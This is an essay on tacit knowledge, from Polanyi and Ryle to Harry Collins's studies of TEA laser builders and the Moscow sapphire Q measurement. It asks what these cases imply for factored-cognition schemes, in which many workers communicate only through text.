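# Tacit knowledge and the failure of written instructions to transfer scientific skill

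## Tacit knowledge and the question it raises for text-only problem solving

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Explicit knowledge is recorded in words, formulas, diagrams or code that a reader can use. Most practical work needs both. A bread recipe gives the oven temperature and the weights of flour, water and salt, and a stranger can follow that part exactly. But a baker judges by feel whether the dough has been kneaded enough, and a beginner who has the recipe but has never handled dough will often produce a dense, heavy loaf.

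Since the 1970s sociologists of science have studied the same gap in laboratories. Scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, but the others sometimes fail until they visit or telephone the original laboratory, or borrow a member of its staff. Some researchers in AI safety have since proposed solving hard problems by dividing them among very many workers, each of whom sees a small part and communicates only in writing. If writing fails to convey a good deal of skill, such schemes may be weaker than they look. How much weaker depends on what kind of knowledge the writing leaves out.

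### Polanyi and Ryle

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known formulation is that "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that this could mean either that people cannot tell everything they know at one time or that they can never tell some of it.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the example of cyclists, who keep their balance with no idea, or a quite wrong idea, of how they do it. He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A batsman has focal awareness of the ball and relies on subsidiary awareness of the bat to hit it. If he looks at the bat instead, he loses the stroke. Polanyi held that people can describe what they know focally but are unsure or ignorant of what they know only in the subsidiary way. He thought perception had the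 same structure, since people recognize a face without being able to list the features they recognize it by, and almost any description they give would fit millions of other faces.

Polanyi thought that some tacit knowledge could be uncovered. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which helps in training. But the pupil still has to discover the knack of combining these acts, which the teacher cannot tell them. To the extent that a lesson depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort, the teacher has not defined what to do. This matters more for written instructions than the slogan does, because it means that the reader has to supply what is missing.

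The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had reached a related conclusion by another route. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, asked what truths a clever chess player knows that would be news to a stupid one. The clever player could pass on every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player could memorize them all, recite them on demand and still play badly, because he would not see which maxim fitted the position or how to apply it. He has knowledge that certain things are so, and he lacks knowledge of how to play. Ryle's target was the view, which he called intellectualist, that the second sort of knowledge is only more of the first. His main argument against it is a regress:

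1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires considering, beforehand, a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering propositions is itself something that people do well or badly. A player can call the wrong maxim to mind.
3. By the supposition, then, considering a proposition intelligently requires considering a further one beforehand, and that one requires another.
4. The series never starts, so no intelligent act could ever begin. Since people do act intelligently, the supposition is false.

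Ryle compared this to borrowing money, which nobody could do if nobody had any. He also used a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if these premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts that too but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and adding more premises of the same sort will never help.

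Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, restates the regress with an example closer to laboratory work. To follow an instruction manual, a person must know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If every skill needed instructions, the skill of applying the manual would need a second manual, and so on. Some skills must therefore work without instructions. The argument does not identify which ones, and it does not rule out that a reader who already has enough of them can learn a new one from text. Ryle himself allowed that novices learn a logician's formula by heart and only later find out where it applies.

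Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge. Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That* questions the division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* discusses the view that a performance is intelligent because of a mental state of grasping a proposition, and objects that framing the dispute in terms of such states begs the question against Ryle. The dispute matters little for the laboratory cases, because a person who has all the written instructions and still cannot do the job poses the same practical problem under either theory.

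### Collins's five kinds

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, came to the subject through fieldwork on how physicists learned to build a new type of laser. In an interview, Fetz and Collins (2018), *Cracking the Crystal in STS*, he recalls that he had never heard of tacit knowledge until a referee told him his paper was about it. Unlike Polanyi, he wants to know how an ability spreads through a group and has little interest in what happens inside one gifted person's mind.

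*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) gives a practical working definition of tacit knowledge as whatever scientists can pass to one another by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulas, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. The words "have not" make the definition wide, because it includes things that someone could write down but nobody has. The paper then distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on. The examples here come from an imaginary bakery, except the last, which is Collins's own.

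| Kind | Why the learner lacks it | Example | Could someone write it down once they noticed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | A baker leaves one ingredient out of a published recipe | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not know what the learner needs to hear, and the learner does not know what to ask | The recipe omits the type of flour, because the baker's town sells only one | Yes |
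| Ostensive | Pointing, showing or feeling conveys what words and pictures cannot | The stretch of dough that is ready for the oven | Only in part: words can direct attention to it but do not replace the feel |
| Unrecognized | The expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters | The baker always uses an old wooden trough, which happens to harbour yeast | Yes, after someone discovers the effect |
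| Uncognized or uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, and learn it by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation | Speaking one's native language in acceptable sentences | Not at present, and perhaps never |

Mismatched salience is a harder case than its "yes" suggests. A new experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, so an expert cannot list them all, and a longer methods section helps only if it happens to cover the right ones. Collins's remedy is for the two parties to watch each other work, so that one notices the other doing something odd. Unrecognized knowledge is harder still, because the expert does not know that a particular habit matters. A visitor can pick up the habit and take it home without either person realizing that they have passed on anything important. As the science improves, people learn which habits mattered and can then pass the knowledge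 on without meeting.

Opinions differ on the last kind. Reductionists expect that physics and chemistry will one day explain all human abilities, in which case this knowledge is merely unrecognized. Others hold that abilities such as language are entirely social and that no account of the brain will explain them. Collins set the dispute aside in 2001, arguing that new experiments will always pass through a stage when nobody fully understands them.

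A difficult procedure can become routine through codification, which means writing tacit knowledge down to make it explicit. Collins mentions two other ways. Enough people may learn the procedure in person that it spreads through a whole community, even though nobody can put it into words. Or a manufacturer may build it into ready-to-use apparatus, so that users no longer need the skill. An experiment that good laboratories once failed at can therefore become a student exercise without anyone having adequately described how to do it.

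### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins classified tacit knowledge again, this time by why it has not been written down. Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten only because someone is keeping it secret or nobody has thought to mention it. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge can be acquired only by living in a community. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires collective knowledge because the unwritten rules between drivers and cyclists, unlike balance, differ from country to country. In another of his examples, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a finished loaf may fall short and still count as good requires collective knowledge.

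*Troubling the Tacit* (Amidon, 2022) explains how the old scheme's categories fit into the new one. Concealed knowledge, mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge all become types of relational knowledge. The new scheme appears to split the remaining category, uncognized knowledge, into somatic knowledge, which lies in nerves and muscles, and collective knowledge, such as language, which belongs to a society.

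Replying to reviewers of the book, Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, says that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, and that collective knowledge will resist this as far as anyone can foresee. The claim about the body needs care. Polanyi worked out a formula for balancing a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer a curve towards that side, and the radius r of the curve must be proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle:

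r ∝ v² / α

At twice the speed, the right curve is four times as wide. No human can ride by calculating this, but a robot with faster reactions might. Collins therefore concludes that this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that what a robot can do has no bearing on how a human rider knows how to ride, and that Collins has slipped from describing the rider's knowledge to describing the task. Thornton seems to be right about human learners. A correct description that no person can act on has not taught anyone to ride, though this reasoning doesn't apply to a machine that can act on it.

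Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, criticizes the weak end of Collins's scheme, relational tacit knowledge. If one person knows something and fails to mention it, the knowledge is explicit for that person and the other is simply ignorant, so nobody holds it tacitly. This is hard to answer as a point about individual minds, but Collins is describing transmission. He observes that until someone supplies the missing piece, relational knowledge looks and feels to the learner just like the other kinds, with which it usually occurs. A failure to copy an experiment from a paper therefore does not show which kind of knowledge the paper lacked. Finding out requires establishing what eventually made the copy work and whether anybody could then write it down.

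### Trees of workers who exchange only text

Factored cognition is the attempt to solve a hard problem by splitting it into small parts and giving each part to a worker who sees little of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organization Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer many questions, but probably not one about spontaneously broken supersymmetry if they have never heard of that branch of physics. Suppose the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes and can delegate in the same way. Three layers of delegation allow 1,010,100 copies, whose combined time is about 126 working years of 2,000 hours each, but no copy spends more than 15 minutes on the physics. In practice, Ought aimed to record people reasoning in small explicit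 steps, train machine learning systems to imitate those steps, and apply the systems repeatedly.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealized version. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would with the machine's help. The result is an endless tree of copies of the person, each consulting further copies. Nobody can build it, but it precisely defines the judgment a person would reach with unlimited help of this kind, which real systems might approximate. A node is one worker in such a tree, who receives a question and returns an answer, both as text. The node's context is everything the worker can read while answering: the question, any accompanying documents, and the answers to any sub-questions the worker has sent out. Anything the worker learns but doesn't write in a message is lost to the rest of the tree.

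Advocates of such trees often point to human institutions. No employee of an aircraft company could design an airliner alone, but the company can, by dividing the work among people with limited time and a limited view. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes how organized groups can outperform any of their members, with markets as one way to combine what many individuals know, but leaves how far groups can exceed individuals for further investigation. Advocates reason that if ordinary people can do this through memos and meetings, a tree of careful and cooperative copies should be able to do at least as well. But employees also train beside one another for years, so the company's success does not show how much the memos contributed to it.

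Laboratory evidence can help here if we distinguish three possible uses of text, because a result about one does not apply to the others.

Text might teach a skill to a newcomer, such as a physicist who has a paper about a laser but has never seen one work, or a node that has to learn about supersymmetry before it can answer. Ryle's chess player and Polanyi's pupil are also examples of this case, and most of the sociology is about it.

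A writer might instead use text to hand over half-finished work to someone already competent. A baker going off shift who leaves a note about the dough in the trough has to record how this dough has behaved, what the baker has tried, and what looked slightly wrong, but does not have to explain baking. Even an exact copy of the first baker would lack this information, and mismatched salience can arise between equals if the writer does not realize which observation the reader will need.

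Workers who already share a skill might instead use text to combine their finished answers, and these messages can be very short. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* addresses the problem that a language model which errs on 1% of steps can be expected to fail after about 100 of them. Its method splits the task into minimal subtasks and takes votes on each. Voting removes errors that workers make independently, but not errors that come from a gap in knowledge all the voters share, and copies of one person start with the same gaps.

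## Building a TEA laser from published descriptions

Collins's first fieldwork was on the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after which laboratories in several other countries tried to build their own. Their professional physicists had papers that described the laser, but the papers were not enough, for reasons more mixed than short accounts usually suggest.

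### How the laser works

A carbon dioxide laser produces infrared light from a mixture of carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. An electric current passes through the gas, and its electrons give the molecules energy by colliding with them. Mirrors at the two ends send light back and forth, and on each pass the excited molecules add more light of the same wavelength. One mirror lets some of the light out as a beam.

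A denser gas has more molecules to carry the energy, so in the late 1960s many laboratories tried to get more power by raising the pressure. They all had trouble because above a few torr (atmospheric pressure is 760 torr), a current through a gas usually collapses into an arc, a thin, hot channel that leaves most of the gas unexcited. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that by early 1970 nobody outside the Canadian laboratory had got such a laser working above about half an atmosphere.

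The TEA laser avoids the arc by sending the current across the beam instead of along it, and in a pulse too short for an arc to build up. The shorter path keeps the voltage manageable, because the voltage a discharge needs rises with the pressure and with the distance it has to cover. According to the figures in *A wide bandwidth detection and display system* (Gibson, Kimmitt and colleagues, 1975), tens of kilovolts will drive a discharge across a centimetre or so of gas at atmospheric pressure. The laser's flash of light lasts a few hundred nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and reaches megawatts of power.

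The early version had a row of pins facing a bar, and builders called it the pin-bar laser. A later version, the double discharge laser, sent a small preliminary discharge through the gas to ionize it, so that the main pulse spread evenly. Collins reports that anyone who had built a pin-bar laser could build another in a few days, while a double discharge laser might take several weeks because of the machining. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, most of it for mirrors and instruments that a laser laboratory would have anyway.

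### The length of a lead

A capacitor stores the charge for the pulse, and a wire called the top lead connects it to the upper electrode. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that people who had only the circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, because it was big and heavy, and ran a lead up to the electrode. The result looked like a laser but wouldn't lase. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, which kept the lead short.

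The length matters because of inductance. Every wire opposes changes in the current it carries, and a longer wire opposes them more. When a capacitor of capacitance C discharges through an inductance L, the current swings back and forth with a period of 2π√(LC). It starts at zero and reaches its first peak after a quarter of a cycle:

t = (π/2)√(LC)

A TEA laser might have a capacitor of 20 nanofarads and a lead with an inductance of 1 microhenry per metre. These values are illustrative and do not come from any laser in Collins's study.

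- With a 10 cm lead, L is 0.1 microhenries and the current peaks after about 70 nanoseconds.
- With a 1 m lead, L is 1 microhenry and the current peaks after about 220 nanoseconds.

The longer lead also lowers the peak current, V√(C/L). If the capacitor starts at 30 kilovolts, the peak drops from about 13,000 amperes to about 4,000. The capacitor holds the same energy in both cases, but with the longer lead it delivers that energy about three times as slowly, which gives an arc more time to form. This calculation ignores the resistance of the gas and the inductance of the rest of the circuit, so it gives only the direction and rough size of the effect, not the lead length at which a real laser would stop working.

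The same circuit diagram is correct for both leads because it doesn't show the length of a wire. Anyone who knows that the length matters can say so in a sentence, but in the early days the owners of working lasers often did not know. In a 2010 magazine article quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Collins writes that scientists built in short top leads by copying existing designs, without knowing why they worked. Thornton objects that this is a strange case of tacit knowledge, since nobody seems to have had any knowledge of the lead at all. Copying produced short leads without any builder responding to their length.

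This seems right as a point about the word "knowledge". The practical result for a reader is the same, because authors cannot deliberately mention something they have not noticed. But a photograph or scale drawing could have recorded the metal frame by accident, just as a visitor could copy it without understanding it. The example therefore counts more against circuit diagrams and short descriptions than against written records in general.

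The example of the top lead comes from Collins's later accounts. In 1974 he used the inductance of a transformer in a laser that another laboratory had built. A member of the Canadian laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, recognized that the laser's success depended on this inductance when people thought it quite insignificant. He credited his previous experience. A less experienced visitor could have examined the same laser, with its owners' full cooperation, and not realized that the inductance mattered.

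### Seven laboratories and twelve links

Collins chose the TEA laser partly because it offered a clear test of whether someone had learned to build one. A working laser's beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. He could therefore compare what people had read, and whom they had met, with whether their laser worked.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He used snowball sampling, asking at each laboratory for the names of others doing the same work. Two were government laboratories and five were university departments. He interviewed their members in some depth, usually with much technical discussion and a tour, and later did interviews at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain.

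A chain of personal referrals might miss a group with no contacts in the field, and such a group would be the most likely to have worked from papers alone. To look for isolated groups, Collins also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications to the Science Research Council, which funded research, and searched for publications citing the original papers. These methods found three, four and one of the seven laboratories he already knew about, respectively, and no new ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because each method missed several of the known laboratories. If their misses were independent, all three would miss a further laboratory about one time in five (4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.21).

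Collins's main finding was that nobody he had spoken to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. A considerable literature existed by then, with about thirteen new papers a quarter citing the original article. The builders who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins counted twelve links through which laboratories got the information for their early lasers. Four involved people moving for a longer period, as visiting fellows, students on placement or temporary workers.

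Seeing a working laser was often not enough to build one. Builders went home, failed, and then made more visits and phone calls. In the Fetz and Collins interview, decades later, Collins remembers "a very clean result", in which everyone with a working laser had spent time with others who had one, and those whose lasers did not work had not. The 1974 paper, however, describes repeated failures among people who had been to see a working laser. Contact with people who had a working laser seems nearly necessary in these cases, but it was certainly not sufficient.

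Collins also found that every laboratory that taught others had built a working laser itself. Respondents twice described failing to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. He concluded that the knowledge cannot be separated from the person who carries it. Two second-hand reports are thin support for such a general claim, and Collins does not specify what the particulars included. But a go-between might fail for a simpler reason, whether or not that claim is true. Someone who has never built the laser can repeat what they were told, but cannot look at a learner's apparatus and notice what is wrong, or answer a question they never thought to ask. The same problem could arise in any scheme in which workers relay answers they did not work out themselves.

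### Banister rail and a copy that did not work

The electrodes of one double discharge laser had a curved shape called the Rogowski profile, which helps keep the electric field even. The laboratory that had the design supplied equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes too difficult to make. But the electrodes that another British laboratory roughed out with templates and a file worked perfectly well, as did the lengths of aluminium banister rail that an American laboratory used.

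In this case, exact information misled the learners. Nobody had told them how much error the laser would tolerate, perhaps because the laboratory that supplied the equations had never tried making the electrodes less accurately. A physicist who receives a precise curve without a stated tolerance will reasonably assume that precision matters. One sentence about the banister rail would have corrected the mistake. Collins estimates that collaboration between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

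Another British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but theirs did not work. They could not explain why and gave up. Collins left them out of his sample because they had only recently entered the field, but their case shows why copying is difficult. Nobody can copy every property of an apparatus, so an "exact" copy matches only in the respects that the copier thinks important.

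Another possible explanation for the failed copy is that the original lasers were unreliable. One scientist told Collins that laboratories did not normally demonstrate their big lasers "because they don't work", or work perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. If so, a faithful copy might also fail for days at a time, and a group might give up on a machine that was about as good as its model. A builder at Origin said he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. Skilled builders could get results, but they could not control the laser well, and no account they wrote could have been more reliable than their own practice.

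The unreliability also makes the role of visits harder to judge. Before the first TEA laser existed, its inventors had been told, in writing and in speech, that the principle could not work. Another respondent was particularly impressed by one design because he had seen it working. Visits may therefore have helped partly by giving people confidence that they would succeed if they persisted, rather than by teaching them skills. Collins's interviews don't separate these two effects.

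### A builder makes a second laser

In these cases, one person has the skill and another needs it. Collins then watched, and physically helped, a scientist who had already built a working TEA laser and wanted another like it. He and the physicist R. G. Harrison described this work in a 1975 paper, *Building a TEA Laser*, and it is also the subject of chapter 3 of Collins's 1985 book on replication, *Changing Order*.

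Thornton recounts that the scientist found it surprisingly difficult to copy his laser, even with explicit instructions and his own experience. The difficulty cannot have come from secrecy, rivalry or a badly written paper. It suggests that he did not know everything that had made his first laser work, and so could not have written it all down for a newcomer. This is stronger evidence for unrecognized knowledge than the failures between laboratories. But it is a single case, and someone who already has the skill can look for a fault in ways that a newcomer cannot.

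The chemist Jay Labinger (1995) criticizes Collins's reading of the episode in *Science as Culture*. He points out that no two experiments can be identical in every respect, and that a major purpose of repeating one is to find out which respects are essential. From the remarks Collins quotes, Labinger thinks the laser builder was doing this. Collins emphasized replication as a demonstration of competence, whereas Labinger thinks a working copy is only part of what the scientist wants.

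Using the banister rail was an accidental experiment of the kind Labinger has in mind, since it showed that the exact curve did not matter much. Some of what the first builders could not explain therefore required further experiments, and better wording in their papers would have made little difference.

### Thin papers and guarded visits

The TEA laser had also been a military secret for two years, and the physicists who built it competed with one another. Either fact could explain the failures without reference to skill.

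Collins has no doubt that at least the early articles were meant to claim priority and little else. A journal rejected Origin's first article because a referee did not find it particularly interesting. Origin then held a news conference, and most British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. The first article in a formal journal followed in June. Some respondents thought that the early articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for others to do it.

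In 1974 Collins wrote that the publications seemed to have had no significant information content, but in a 2021 Physics Today interview he said that the journals had very good information about how to build the laser. The earlier judgment deserves more weight because he made it while he was interviewing the people who had tried to use the papers. But if it is right, their failure to build the laser from the papers is less surprising. If authors deliberately leave out what a reader needs, we can learn little from the reader's failure about what a full and honest description could achieve.

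A better test was beginning when Collins wrote. A recent article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* gave unusually complete instructions for a double discharge laser. They included scale drawings, mechanical and electrical layouts, coordinates for the curved parts, photographs, directions for making a special machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build the laser from this article, and Collins did not yet know the outcome. Its members first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to contract the work out.

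So even this group did not work from text alone. But they had a specific doubt, and a phone call resolved it without anyone having to show them anything. At least part of what Collins calls personal contact was conversation, and a written exchange might have worked as well if the authors had answered. His study therefore gives much better evidence about fixed documents than about exchanges in which the learner can ask questions.

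Visitors met with secrecy too, although nobody reported an outright refusal. Nearly everyone told Collins at the start of an interview that anybody could look around, but scientists at some laboratories showed visitors only parts of the apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which works well as concealment because visitors do not know what to ask. Scientists admitted to this tactic only after detailed technical probing, and one said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

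Rivalry also shaped who learned from whom. Most of the British links ran through one government defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. It was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from helping them. The other laboratories mostly did not cooperate, and many did not know that others were working on the laser. When they learned the others' names through Collins's interviews, they arranged no new contacts. He later deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and it did not get in touch. Friendship and shared training helped where they existed. One North American link arose because a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man for someone in another department of the laboratory that had the laser.

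Secrecy probably explains a good deal of the failure, and Collins included concealment in his account from the beginning. But it fits poorly with cases such as the transformer and the second laser, where the expert did not know the missing information and so could not have hidden it. It also fits poorly with the conduct of Origin and one other North American laboratory, which had sold patent rights and had a commercial interest in their licensees' success. Both gave the licensees engineers' drawings and still provided continuing consultancy, although consultancy is normal in licensing and does not prove that the drawings were inadequate.

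Later writers have sometimes blurred these causes. *'Tacit knowledge'*, Gourlay's review of how researchers have applied the term, lists the laser among situations where one group can do something but cannot fully explain it to others "despite their best efforts". This description fits Collins's later sapphire study, in which Russian physicists came to Britain to demonstrate their method, but several of the laser builders plainly did not make their best efforts. Gourlay recommends keeping the term for cases where people's behaviour depended on knowledge they were unaware of. By that standard, much of the knowledge that did not pass between the laser laboratories was not tacit.

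Collins includes secrets in what he calls relational tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, takes up this category because it exposes ambiguities in the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge. But secrets must be distinguished from unnoticed omissions when judging what text can convey, because a cooperative writer could include a secret.

The small sample, seven laboratories and twelve links, also limits the conclusions. Collins did not count the attempts to build from text alone, so the study gives no failure rate. The laboratories that made contact may also have differed from the others in experience or persistence. Collins chose the case to illustrate an argument and did not claim that it was representative. He said that it was probably "untypically suitable" because the field was new and much of the relevant skill was embodied in visible equipment.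 In an older field, scientists would have learned more of the unwritten skill during their training, and a paper could rely on it.

The field developed quickly. By 1974 a British government laboratory had made a sealed TEA laser, now in the Science Museum Group's collection, that weighed about two kilograms and had a peak power of a megawatt. *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (Maggs, 1976) describes a laser designed at Essex University and intended to incorporate everything builders had learned by 1974 about the practical difficulties. The finished system was to be moved to Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where physicists could use it without learning to build one.

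### What passes from one builder to another

The sociologist Trevor Pinch, who had written books with Collins, criticized Collins's wider work for reasons beyond sample size. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) asks what empirical support Collins has for the properties he gives to tacit knowledge, and questions the conclusions he draws from some of his examples. Pinch also finds a tension between tacit knowledge and Collins's other well-known idea, the experimenters' regress.

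The experimenter's regress arises when scientists disagree about what an experiment ought to find. In the early 1970s, physicists could not tell whether a gravitational-wave detector worked unless they knew whether it should be detecting waves, and they could not find that out without a working detector. Collins argued that they settled such disputes by social agreement. But his account of tacit knowledge treats a skill as something real that a builder either has or lacks, and treats a working laser as proof of it. If scientists decide by agreement what counts as "working", it is not obvious that the laser can prove who has the skill.

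Collins gave an answer in interviews, although he was not replying to Pinch. Everyone agreed that a TEA laser worked if it could make a wall smoke, whereas the test for gravitational waves was in dispute. He also told Fetz that since 1981 he has treated relativism only as a method for studying science, which no longer commits him to denying that nature makes things turn out as they do. This is enough to defend the laser study, which needs only a test that nobody contested. There is still some doubt about how cleanly he could sort the laboratories by whether their lasers worked, if the larger ones worked on one day in five.

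Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, doubts that any shared hidden thing passes between people when they learn a skill. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that writers routinely confuse "collective" with "social". He charges that Collins claims a kind of knowledge that belongs to a group but has evidence only of people interacting. Turner thinks an account of those interactions would explain everything that collective knowledge is supposed to explain.

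The laser study gives some support to this. Collins wrote in 1974 that a participant in the flow of knowledge was part of "a small scientific culture". Yet the builders used different electrodes and disagreed about which design was best, and some versions of the laser seem to have worked by a different physical mechanism from others. Each laboratory adjusted its apparatus until it worked, with help from people who had done the same. All of this can be described without supposing that a single body of knowledge was copied from one group to the next.

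Turner, in his *Introduction* to *Understanding the Tacit*, summarizes Collins as holding that two things can perform the same function without having similar causes, so the copies need not match internally. Collins bases the collective part of his position on the example of language. In a passage that Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes, he argues that no individual decides what counts as the language, so each speaker can only "borrow" it from the community.

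That defence is plausible for language, which changes as its speakers change, but less convincing for the laser, because the gas would arc or not arc whatever the community thought. If Turner is right about cases like this, the learner needs practice with a real apparatus and correction when something goes wrong, and a teacher is only one source of correction. Collins allowed that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything. He noted that Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin in building a double discharge laser.

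## Repeating the Moscow sapphire measurement

Secrecy and rivalry make the failures with the laser hard to interpret. Collins's later study of a sapphire measurement is easier to interpret because a physicist who knew how to do the measurement worked beside others who did not and tried to help them. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals rang far longer than anyone elsewhere could make them ring. Physicists at the University of Glasgow got a comparable result in June 1999, during the third of three week-long visits between the two laboratories.

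### What the quality factor measures

The quality factor, or Q, of a vibrating object describes how slowly it loses energy. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Bourhill, Ivanov and Tobar (2015), in *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator*, calculate it from the frequency f of the vibration and the time τ in which its amplitude falls to about 37% of its starting value:

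Q = πτf, so τ = Q/(πf)

The crystals in Collins's study vibrated about 40,000 times a second, and the highest Q the Moscow group reported was 400 million. This gives a τ of about 53 minutes. At a Q of 50 million, roughly the best anyone else had managed, τ is less than 7 minutes.

In his journal article Collins says that ringdown times can be of the order of tens of years. That is far too long, since even the best Moscow crystal would lose half its amplitude in about 37 minutes. He may have read Q as a number of seconds, because 400 million seconds is nearly 13 years. The slip does not affect his argument. His figure of about 20 minutes for a good reading of a high-Q crystal is consistent with the formula, by which the amplitude falls by nearly a third in that time.

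Physicists wanted high-Q materials for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A passing wave changes the distance between the mirrors by as little as one part in 10²², and the jiggling of atoms in a warm mirror can hide so small a change. In a high-Q material, most of this jiggling happens close to the mirror's natural frequencies of vibration, which are typically well above the detectors' working range of about 10 hertz to a few kilohertz. Sneddon's Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Investigations of Internal Mechanical Loss Factors of Test Mass Materials* (2001), puts the Q of sapphire at almost ten times that of the best fused silica, the glass used in the detectors of the time.

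To measure Q, the experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire around its middle and clamp the two ends of the thread above it. They put the crystal in a vacuum chamber, set it ringing with an alternating electric field, switch off the field, and use a laser to follow the vibration as it dies away. Some energy escapes into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and these losses add to the crystal's own:

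1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else)

If a crystal has a true Q of 400 million but the reading is 50 million, seven-eighths of the lost energy has gone somewhere other than the crystal. Nearly every mistake lowers the reading because it lets energy escape in this way. A mistake that raised the reading would usually have to feed energy into the crystal at exactly the crystal's own frequency, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

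### The visits and the result

Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia tried to match the Moscow readings, but before the summer of 1999 none got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results, and others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals. Early Russian work on sapphire had been for cruise missile guidance systems, and the Moscow group apparently did nothing to clarify whether its crystals were special.

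In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to have a Q of 100 million. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 suspensions, each at several vacuum pressures, but measured no Q above about 20 million. When they emailed Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the sample was not as good as he had told them.

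Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week and measured a Q of over 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result. According to the working-paper version of Collins's study, news came by 10 September that a Glasgow physicist who had been there for Checkhov's visits had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The highest reading in Sneddon's thesis is 259 million, well short of Moscow's 400 million.

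The American crystals showed that the Russian results did not depend on a material that nobody else had. But differences between crystals may still explain some of the earlier low readings. Sneddon reports the high figure for one sample of a commercial American sapphire called HEMEX. *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, by Locke, Tobar and Ivanov in Perth, reports 140 million for one HEMEX cylinder and 17 million for another that differed only in diameter. Some Western groups may have measured mediocre crystals fairly well. Glasgow's three weeks of failure are weak evidence about skill, because the crystal may not have been capable of a much higher reading.

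Collins claims that missing tacit knowledge caused at least some of the delay. He does not count the attempts that Western groups made, so "20 years" is the age of the Russian claim, not the time others spent working on it. The success in June 1999 also followed a new crystal, an expert in the room and a very long week of work, and nobody tested the effects of these changes separately.

### What Glasgow learned

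Collins interviewed the Glasgow group and watched some of their work in the summer of 1999. He sorted most of what they had learned into his categories of tacit knowledge.

| Matter | Glasgow's earlier practice | Moscow practice | Collins's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Accept a Q after several matching runs in a morning | Make tiny changes for days before believing a reading | Treated separately, as knowing how hard the task is |
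| Pumping time | About two and a half hours before each run | About half as long, saving the best vacuum for a final run | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Length of suspension | Similar to that in a full-scale detector | As short as possible | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Clamping | The principle was already in print | Repeated minute adjustments | Mainly ostensive, with some mismatched salience and unrecognized knowledge |
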